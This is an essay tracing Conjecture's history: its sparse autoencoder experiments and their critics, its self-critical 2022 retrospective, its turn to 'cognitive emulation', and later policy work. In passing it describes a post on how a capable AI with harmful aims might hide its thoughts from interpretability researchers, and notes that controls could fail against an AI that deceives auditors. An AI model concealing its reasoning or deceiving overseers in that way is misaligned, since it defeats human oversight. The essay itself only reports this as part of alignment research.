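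The team then trained a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters on the Wikipedia articles in EleutherAI's Pile. Leahy had wanted Conjecture to study its own models, and this was a tiny one. The team ran autoencoders on the activations of its MLP neurons (1,024 per layer), but the signs were inconclusive. Even in the largest dictionary, with 102,400 entries, every feature activated at some point. The average similarity between dictionaries of different sizes never exceeded about 0.4, so they had mostly learned different features.

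If the largest dictionary was still too small, the model had more than 100,000 features in a residual stream of 256 dimensions, or about 400 per dimension. The team called the evidence for this very weak. They worried that, if the estimate was right, extracting a large model's features could cost more than training it, and that developers might do better to build models without superposition. Sharkey later regretted publishing the number because many people took it more seriously than the team had.

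The autoencoders had probably not trained for long enough. In early 2023 the three researchers tried again with an even smaller language model, which had 64 neurons in each MLP layer. The slides *Minor sparse coding update* compared the results with those from the artificial data, and this time the two sets of results looked much more alike. According to *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, the layer they studied seemed to have between 512 and 1,024 features, about 600 of them easy to label, or roughly ten per neuron. One responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". The team presented even these findings very tentatively.

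Choosing the dictionary's size remained difficult. In May 2023, Anthropic's researchers wrote on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that they did not really know what a feature was. They found it hard to tell whether a dictionary had captured every feature or had started splitting single features into several. They mentioned the team's signs as one proposed way to tell, but did not think the problem was solved.

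Conjecture had described the experiment in detail but kept its code private. When outside researchers reproduced the results on artificial data in June 2023, they had to write their own code, which they put on GitHub. They explained in *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* that the original was proprietary. Practice varied within the Conjecture team, since Millidge and Black had released the code for their SVD post a few weeks before the sparse autoencoder post.

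### The work moves to EleutherAI's server

The best-known follow-up is *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). Its five authors, including Sharkey, who supervised the project after leaving Conjecture, credit the December post with motivating their work. They trained autoencoders mainly on the residual streams of two of EleutherAI's Pythia models, using text from the Pile.

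EleutherAI's website lists the paper among the group's own, and EleutherAI's head counted it among the group's recent work in a forum comment. This surprised another commenter, who thought that people at Apollo Research, Sharkey's new organisation, had done most of the work on it. EleutherAI's head replied that Hoagy Cunningham had opened a thread in the server's channel for community projects that June, and that the work had moved there. Three authors gave EleutherAI as an affiliation, an option the group offers all its volunteers. CoreWeave supplied the computing power through EleutherAI, and Biderman, Gao and Belrose were among those who advised or commented. The idea and supervision therefore came from a former Conjecture researcher, while EleutherAI provided the models, access to computing power and a public place to work.

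To test whether the features had a clear meaning, Cunningham and colleagues showed GPT-4 passages in which a feature activated and asked it to describe the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activations on other passages. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. On average, the learned features scored higher than single dimensions of the stream, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost vanished by the last. Many individual scores were modest. The first five features in one dictionary ranged from −0.11, for a supposed feature for actions, to 0.57, for one that responded mainly to the number 5.

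The team also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. They took a sentence in which Alice gives Bob a snack and replaced parts of the model's activations with those from a version of the sentence about Vanessa. Replacing a few learned features changed the model's prediction as much as replacing more directions from principal component analysis, a close relative of SVD. In another test, removing a feature for apostrophes mainly lowered the probability of a following "s", as in "let's".

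But the dictionaries left out much of the information in the activations. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of the smaller model with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Its predictions became about as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely tokens, instead of 25. No single value of α stood out as best, either. Making the dictionary sparser always reduced accuracy somewhat, which suggested that there might be no single correct set of features.

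Training took much less compute than Conjecture had feared, with each run taking less than an hour on one GPU. In *Sparse Autoencoders Future Work*, Logan Riggs reported that the group had made a lot of progress in four months, and listed ideas for others to pursue. One reader replied that they would get in touch on Discord to take part.

Anthropic pursued the same approach in parallel. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, published on its Transformer Circuits Thread in October 2023, Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of up to about 131,000 features on 8 billion data points. It noted that others had investigated the method independently, including in interim reports that led to the Cunningham paper.

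Sharkey estimated in a later review that the December post had sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months, and thought that this partly justified Conjecture's policy of publishing "quick, scrappy results". The low end may be more accurate for Anthropic, whose researchers commented on the post that they were already working on something very similar. The post more plausibly sped up the Cunningham paper, which grew directly out of it. Quick publication also spread the figure of 100,000 features, but this seems minor compared with giving outsiders a method they could improve within months.

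### Sparse autoencoders in 2025 and 2026

Sharkey's review also listed weaknesses in the method. The sparsity penalty makes the coefficients too small. In the example with three features, a coefficient of 2 reproduces the activations exactly, but the loss is lowest at 1.95 because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error. More seriously, the autoencoder learns directions that are easy to separate, which may not be the ones the network uses in its calculations. A list of features also doesn't explain how they interact.

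Some later criticism concerns how the two parts of the loss distort what the autoencoder learns. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studies cases in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates in its place. Suppose a model represents the word "snake" with one feature for snakes and another for words beginning with S, each with strength 1 and at right angles to the other. Using both adds 2 to the penalty before multiplying by α, while a single combined direction can represent the word with a coefficient of 1.41. The autoencoder may then learn a feature that appears to mean "begins with S" but does not activate for "snake", and a researcher who relied on it would miss such exceptions.

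Correlated features cause a related problem even without a sparsity penalty. In *Feature Hedging* (2025), Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso show that an autoencoder with fewer entries than there are true features will merge features that tend to occur together. For example, half of the inputs containing feature A might also contain feature B, with equal strength and at right angles to A. If the autoencoder has room for only one direction, pointing it exactly along A gives an average squared error of 0.5 across all inputs containing A. Tilting it 32 degrees towards B reduces the error to 0.19, so the autoencoder learns a mixture, although A alone would be easier to understand.

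Conjecture's researchers had foreseen that too small a dictionary might learn combinations of correlated features. They expected a large enough dictionary to solve the problem, but Chanin and colleagues think autoencoders for language models almost certainly have too few entries. Making them larger leaves more room for features to split or absorb one another. There may be no size at which the learned features match the model's own, a much less hopeful picture than the artificial data suggested.

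*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) raises a different doubt. If the method also finds interpretable features in an untrained transformer, then finding them in a trained model is weak evidence of what the model has learned. Text has its own structure, and a network with random weights preserves some of it, for instance by giving the same token similar activations each time. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison with random directions in a trained model does not rule out the possibility that the features reflect this structure.

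It has also been hard to show that the features are useful. In April 2024 Google DeepMind wrote in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* that the team was unsure how much interpretability research, including work on sparse autoencoders, would help with safety. The team did improve one method of steering a model's output, which adds a vector to the model's activations, by removing irrelevant features from that vector. It described this as one of the first successes of sparse autoencoders in controlling language models.

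Sharkey has since moved on to parameter decomposition, a method of splitting up a network's weights that he and Braun later applied to a whole language model. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *41 - Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), he said that conceptual and practical problems with sparse autoencoders were part of the reason. Both methods try to describe a network with as few simple parts as possible, but Sharkey wanted to describe the computation itself, while an autoencoder describes its results.

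Even so, sparse autoencoders remain a standard tool. Kris Sankaran's course notes *Sparse Autoencoders* (April 2026) present them as a way to separate a language model's representations into interpretable parts. EleutherAI maintains a free library that can train them on every second layer of Llama 3 8B using a single server with eight GPUs. Llama 3 8B is about 250 times the size of Conjecture's first test model.

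## Why Conjecture replaced its first agenda

On 25 February 2023, about ten weeks after the sparse autoencoder post, Conjecture announced a new main line of research called cognitive emulation. Until then, its researchers had studied large neural networks, hoping to make them safe. The company now wanted to build AI that instead reasons in human-like steps and has known limits. It had prepared for a change of direction the previous November, when it severely criticized its first eight months in a retrospective.

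### The verdict of November 2022

Conjecture wrote that most of its work had made no meaningful progress on alignment. It had found no new method that made neural networks more interpretable. Alignment researchers often divide the problem into setting a training goal that captures what people want and making sure the trained system pursues that goal, and Conjecture had solved neither part. Its efforts to coordinate with other organisations had not slowed AI capabilities relative to safety.

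Conjecture wanted results that would make people think "woah, that really works". Because it expected AGI soon, it thought alignment research had to move much faster than science normally does. It did not think that working hard or doing better than other groups would make up for leaving the problem unsolved. It saw good software for running language models as only a means to an end. It saw its sponsorship of two training programmes for alignment researchers, ARENA and a London group of SERI MATS, the same way, though it called this sponsorship a bright spot.

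Conjecture also gave itself little credit for original ideas. *Circumventing interpretability*, a July 2022 post, discussed how a capable AI with harmful aims might hide its thoughts from researchers trying to read them. The company believed the post treated the problem more thoroughly than any earlier work, but rated it lower, as it did the polytope paper, because it dealt with concepts rather than techniques.

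Few alignment results from any organisation in 2022 would have met this standard, so it was a poor way to choose between lines of research, though a useful reminder that alignment remained unsolved.

In November, Conjecture still believed that many different approaches offered the best chance of success, but it wrote that limited funding now required one unifying agenda. It was drafting a plan to combine mechanistic interpretability, the study of language models, epistemology and research tools, so it still intended to continue with interpretability. It was not planning to shrink, since it was hiring for at least nine roles.

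The founders meanwhile changed their minds about coordination. In March they doubted that anyone could get AI organisations to cooperate on safety. By November they were working directly on coordination, and hoped public debates might persuade researchers to change their agendas. On 11 December Gabriel Alfour and Paul Christiano debated on Slack why they disagreed about alignment. Conjecture published the transcript more than a year later.

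### Replies from other researchers

Conjecture's team had visited Ben Pace's offices in the San Francisco Bay Area. Pace was glad that Conjecture distinguished between publishing work it liked and making progress on alignment. Pace had expected the team to be less competent and less focused on the problem, and rated the outcome at about the 88th percentile of those Pace had considered likely. Pace was more worried about the planned products. Pace thought that a business might need three to five years of concentrated effort to become clearly profitable, that the research would suffer in the meantime, and that a striking product would draw competitors and money into AI. If Conjecture had to sell something, Pace preferred that it do so in a small market it could have to itself, without mentioning machine learning.

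Pace also thought the coordination work was misguided, because Conjecture seemed so keen for everyone to be friends that people might never hear that their work could be dangerous. Neel Nanda, who had questioned the polytope paper that autumn, could not comment on what Conjecture had done, but disagreed with Pace about cooperation in general. Nanda gave the example of a campaigner against factory farming who works with chicken farmers and presumably does not tell them everything she thinks.

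Nanda agreed that Conjecture's research had not reached the hard core of alignment, and thought some of its mistakes would be easy to fix. Nanda was enthusiastic about the promise to publish rough results. Interpretability had many questions on which one person could find something mildly interesting in a day. Conjecture's staff were also freer than academics to share half-finished work, since most of them did not need to worry about a rival publishing first.

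Alex Flint, another commenter, came closest to asking whether eight months was long enough to judge a research programme, a question neither Pace nor Nanda raised. Flint wrote that alignment had always been a long slog, and that the people who had made real progress seemed to have stared at the problem for long periods. Flint then asked how Conjecture decided what to work on in a two-week sprint.

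Eight months was probably too short to judge the interpretability work. Conjecture's verdict was a poor guide to what the team was about to produce, since the team published its sparse autoencoder post only three weeks later. Conjecture could reply, correctly, that sparse autoencoders have still not made any AI safe.

### What Conjecture proposed to build

*Cognitive Emulation*, the post that introduced the new agenda, describes a way to build bounded systems. A system is bounded if its developers can predict what it will be able to do and keep it within those limits. GPT-3 is not bounded, since people kept discovering new abilities in it long after OpenAI released it. Researchers can predict fairly well how much better a larger model will be at guessing the next token, but not which abilities it will gain. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model without knowing until afterwards.

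Conjecture blamed this on what it called Magic, meaning any computation that works without anyone understanding how. Most of machine learning is Magic, and so is much of human intuition. The company accepted that useful systems would need some of it, but wanted to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was. It compared this approach to the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors by default. A programmer who needs to switch the protection off has to mark that code as unsafe, so anyone checking the program knows where to look.

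Suppose an engineer wants to know whether an old bridge can carry a heavier lorry. A large language model might give an answer and a persuasive explanation, but the explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer. A system closer to Conjecture's idea might confine the Magic to one step, using a neural network only to read measurements from the drawings. Ordinary code would then apply the standard formulas and compare the result with the permitted load. If the network read a 3 as an 8, the engineer could easily find the wrong measurement and correct it.

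"Emulation" refers to the logic of human thought, not the brain. Under Conjecture's plan, a step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, provided that it gave the results human reasoning would give and did nothing else that went unnoticed. The plan therefore differs from an older idea, simulating a particular person's brain. Someone might trust such a simulation because they trusted the person and the copying process, but they still wouldn't understand how it worked. Conjecture wanted a system whose workings people could inspect, and which would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

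### Why a bounded system might be safer

To align a general model, developers have to make it pursue the right aims in every situation it might meet, even unforeseen ones, and the model may be smarter than they are. Conjecture thought it would be far simpler to build a system that could not do much more than a person can.

Societies have long experience of managing people. A bank, for example, knows roughly what a clerk can do in a day, how clerks make mistakes and how some of them steal, and its audits and passwords depend on that knowledge. The same controls might fail against an AI that could guess passwords or deceive auditors far better than any clerk. Conjecture therefore proposed to judge cognitive emulations by whether they could replace the people in a procedure without much change in how it works. It claimed only that societies know roughly when people can be trusted and how much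 damage they can do, not that people are reliably good.

Conjecture also noted that people can apply their abilities to many tasks, from designing experiments to spending months trying to finish a video game a few seconds faster. The company expected a system with human-like reasoning to be just as flexible, and thought it could build one without most human emotions and desires. Such systems could help solve the problems Conjecture had been unable to solve, including how to align an AI much more capable than people.

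Conjecture acknowledged that a malicious or careless user could still do great harm with a cognitive emulation, that nobody should leave one to run the world unsupervised, and that progress would be slower. It compared cognitive emulation to the chess program Deep Blue and the other approach to AlphaZero. Deep Blue needed a great deal of specialised human work, yet it was far weaker than AlphaZero, which was in some ways simpler. The company took no credit for the basic ideas and wrote that Chris Olah, the research organisation Ought and others had proposed similar ones.

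### What became of interpretability

Conjecture did not explain in the proposal why interpretability was no longer central, but the reason is fairly clear from the plan. Interpretability researchers try to work out what procedure a finished network has learned, and developers who build a system from parts they understand have much less to work out. Conjecture had also concluded in November that its interpretability research did not yet let anyone do anything new. The company had argued the previous July that a capable AI might learn to hide its thoughts, which would make reading them risky to depend on.

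Interpretability still had a role in the new agenda, because some parts of the planned systems would be neural networks and somebody would have to check that they did only what they were supposed to do. The proposal also recommended learning everything possible from current systems before building stronger ones. One reader guessed that this meant a lot of interpretability research, with Conjecture explaining a language model piece by piece until little Magic remained. The reader liked this idea but had closely studied only one relevant result. That result gave a clear match only for one-layer linear models, which are nothing like GPT-3.

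Conjecture did not take that direction, at least in public. In May 2023 it published a post on finding what a network's components do by giving them the values they would have had for a different input. It lists no further interpretability work in the next nine months.

### Readers' doubts about the plan

Conjecture kept most of the technical details to itself because other companies were racing to build powerful AI. This left readers of *Cognitive Emulation* on LessWrong with little to assess, and several complained. One asked for a single concrete line of research. Another wrote that if developers knew how to make human-like systems without Magic, there would hardly be an alignment problem, so the post read more like a wish than a research agenda. A more sympathetic reader was pleased to see what looked like a plan, but could not be optimistic without the details. The critics who wrote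 about Conjecture that June found it had still not answered these requests.

This was a serious omission because the general approach had a discouraging history. One commenter pointed out that researchers had tried for decades before deep learning to build AI from understandable parts, with poor results, and made rapid progress only after they accepted methods they did not understand. Another reader said the project would have been much more attractive seven years earlier. Conjecture had to explain why it would succeed now, but it had chosen not to publish the part of the plan that might have explained this.

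Other objections did not depend on the details. A person's abilities have no fixed upper limit. Arithmetic, for example, was hard for almost everyone until people invented a better way of writing numbers. A limit on one system's abilities also does little to limit what a thousand copies of it could do together at many times human speed. Conjecture could try to limit the number and speed of the copies too, but its bound would then depend on how people used the system as well as how they built it.

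Another worry was that nobody would choose a cognitive emulation if a less safe AI could do more. One reader asked whether Conjecture expected to compete with ordinary deep learning or to persuade lawmakers to ban it. An intern who spent that summer at Conjecture later wrote an account of its strategy, which the company's staff commented on. The intern explained that the plan assumed international rules would stop others from building more powerful but unsafe systems. This assumption makes the proposal more coherent, but it also means that even successful technical work could be of little use unless governments acted.

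One reader greatly lowered their estimate of Conjecture's value, arguing that other laboratories could immediately use its interpretability research and its account of simulators, whereas cognitive emulation would matter only if the company was extraordinarily successful. Someone else replied that nobody knew how to solve alignment, so a different approach that was not obviously bad was worth trying. Both points are reasonable, and the later work on sparse autoencoders supports the first.

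### The critique of June 2023

In June 2023 a long anonymous critique of Conjecture appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong as part of a series on alignment organisations. The critics thought all of Conjecture's published research combined would fall short of a workshop paper, which is held to a lower standard than a full conference paper. They wrote that the posts often left assumptions unstated, did not say how confident the researchers were, and used evidence that seemed cherry-picked. They also noted that the company had published nothing in a peer-reviewed venue. Conjecture thought it had polished its work too much, but the critics found many of its posts hard to follow.

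Some of these complaints hold up when checked against the posts, especially for "Simulators". But the critics based their judgement mainly on three pieces that Conjecture's leaders had been excited about in the third quarter of 2022: "Simulators", the polytope paper and the infohazard policy. The posts on weight matrices and sparse autoencoders, which other researchers have used more than the polytope paper, came later. The critics mentioned both but did not assess either in detail.

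The critics linked the quality of the work to inexperience. Leahy had about two years of professional experience in machine learning, and they knew of no major advance that any senior staff member had made before joining. They contrasted this with Christiano, who had helped develop an influential method of training AI from human preferences before founding a research group of only about three people. One commenter objected that Beren Millidge surely counted as a senior technical expert. Others thought that a chief executive's job was to raise money and lead people, which did not require a record of published research.

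The critics also thought Conjecture had grown too quickly, without a research direction that clearly justified it. A larger team has to spend more time on management, and people who have invested in a project are reluctant to abandon it. The critics advised the company to stop hiring junior staff until it had an agenda that other alignment researchers found exciting. Another commenter concluded instead that the company needed more people and money because cognitive emulation was so ambitious. The change of agenda gives the critics some support, because Conjecture had built a sizeable interpretability team only months before it decided to concentrate on something else.

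Outsiders cannot check some of the charges. The critics alleged that Conjecture had described its plans differently to investors and to donors, and had exaggerated its standing in the field when talking to governments. They relied on unnamed sources and said confidentiality prevented them from giving details. A commenter who had talked to current and former staff had heard that every investor knew about the company's focus on safety, but the critics stood by their sources.

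In its reply, Conjecture agreed with the critique's main point about research, that its output had been weak, and noted that it had already said so in public. It complained that the critique focused on strategies it had abandoned and ignored its current one. It also believed that most of the material came from confidential talks with funders in August 2022. The critics replied that more than 90% was public information or their own impressions, and that they could hardly assess an agenda whose details Conjecture would not share. They removed two passages that might have come from those talks and softened the tone.

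### Commenters who disagreed

A commenter who had doubts about cognitive emulation and the company's leadership gave the fullest defence of the research. They argued that Conjecture was looking for a rare big success, so most of its projects were bound to fail. Conjecture had labelled many posts as preliminary, so the commenter thought it made little sense to hold those posts to conference standards. They knew several independent researchers who had changed direction because of the posts on weight matrices and sparse coding, and they thought each of those posts had taken about three people two weeks.

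The critics welcomed this information but did not accept the argument. They replied that if the successes count, the cost of the failures should too, and that ten million dollars and a team of twenty was a lot to spend on speculation. Another researcher asked how anyone could decide what to fund if a group could excuse a lack of results by saying it was hoping for a big one. The defender answered that people should judge a young organisation by how it works, because good methods may not have produced anything yet. By that measure, Conjecture had done quite well, since it had noticed that its first projects were too slow and changed how it worked.

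A commenter who had known some of the founders in EleutherAI's early days considered Leahy a friend and was not persuaded by the criticism of his character, but shared some of the frustration with the research. They thought only a few posts, such as the polytope paper and "Circumventing interpretability", had reached the quality and originality they expected of the team. They wrote that the main ideas of "Simulators" had existed since at least mid-2021 and that another year of work had not made them technically precise. They were unsure whether to blame the secrecy, the usual troubles of a new company or the difficulty of the subject. They also suggested that outside experts review the work on cognitive emulation, because Conjecture seemed to be trying to do cognitive science entirely on its own.

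This is among the more useful opinions in the discussion because the commenter knew what the founders could do and had no obvious wish to harm them, but it is still one person's view. It also shows how little people agreed on which work was good. Conjecture had called the practical use of polytopes negligible, while other readers considered "Simulators" the most important idea of 2022.

### Departures and reasons for the change

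According to the critics, janus was a pseudonym shared by two people, who left Conjecture in late 2022. Many of the interpretability researchers left after the change to cognitive emulation, including Lee Sharkey, who had led the work on sparse autoencoders. Within a few months, the company had lost the people behind its most popular essay and its most influential method. The timing suggests that the interpretability researchers left because of the new agenda, though some may have had other reasons. janus's departure is harder to connect with the new agenda because it came before the announcement.

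Conjecture said it narrowed its research partly because alignment funders had given it less money than it wanted. That explains why it could afford only one agenda, but not why it chose this one. The project was slow and expensive, and Conjecture would not disclose its details, so it was not an obvious way to attract donors or investors.

Weak results were a better reason to give up interpretability, and Conjecture was clearly disappointed with them. But by its own standard nothing else had worked either, and cognitive emulation had no results at all. Conjecture must also have believed that even good interpretability research would not be enough.

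Fear that time was running out also played a part. A week before announcing the new agenda, Conjecture published *AGI in sight*, which said that the world had entered the end-game for AGI and that humanity was losing. But Conjecture had already taken a five-year timeline seriously in April 2022, when it chose interpretability. A slower way to build AI is also a strange choice when time is short, unless somebody can slow everyone else down.

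The founders' change of mind therefore seems the most important reason for the new agenda. In April 2022 they expected others to build AGI by making neural networks larger, and they wanted to find ways to align it. By February 2023 they regarded the race to do this as dangerous in itself and wanted to offer an alternative. They had also become more hopeful about coordination, without which the alternative had little chance. It is unclear which founder changed his mind first, but Leahy held the only board seat, so the company could not easily have changed course against his wishes.

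### From cognitive software to policy

Conjecture spent the following years on products and policy. In July 2023 it advised the British government on priorities for its new £100 million AI taskforce. That October it proposed MAGIC, an international consortium that would develop advanced AI while its member states enforced a ban on anyone else doing so. The company also continued to develop cognitive emulation, which *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes as AI that reproduces trusted human reasoning in work ranging from emails to spaceship design. After Verbalize, it turned to what it called cognitive software, and in December 2024 it published a roadmap for building it.

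In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was drawing to a close. Its website still names cognitive emulation as its research agenda, but the newest article there is the 2024 roadmap. Leahy moved to ControlAI, a non-profit he had previously advised, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. He is its US executive director, and its profile *Connor Leahy* describes him as focused on policy and lists the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore among the countries whose governments he has briefed.
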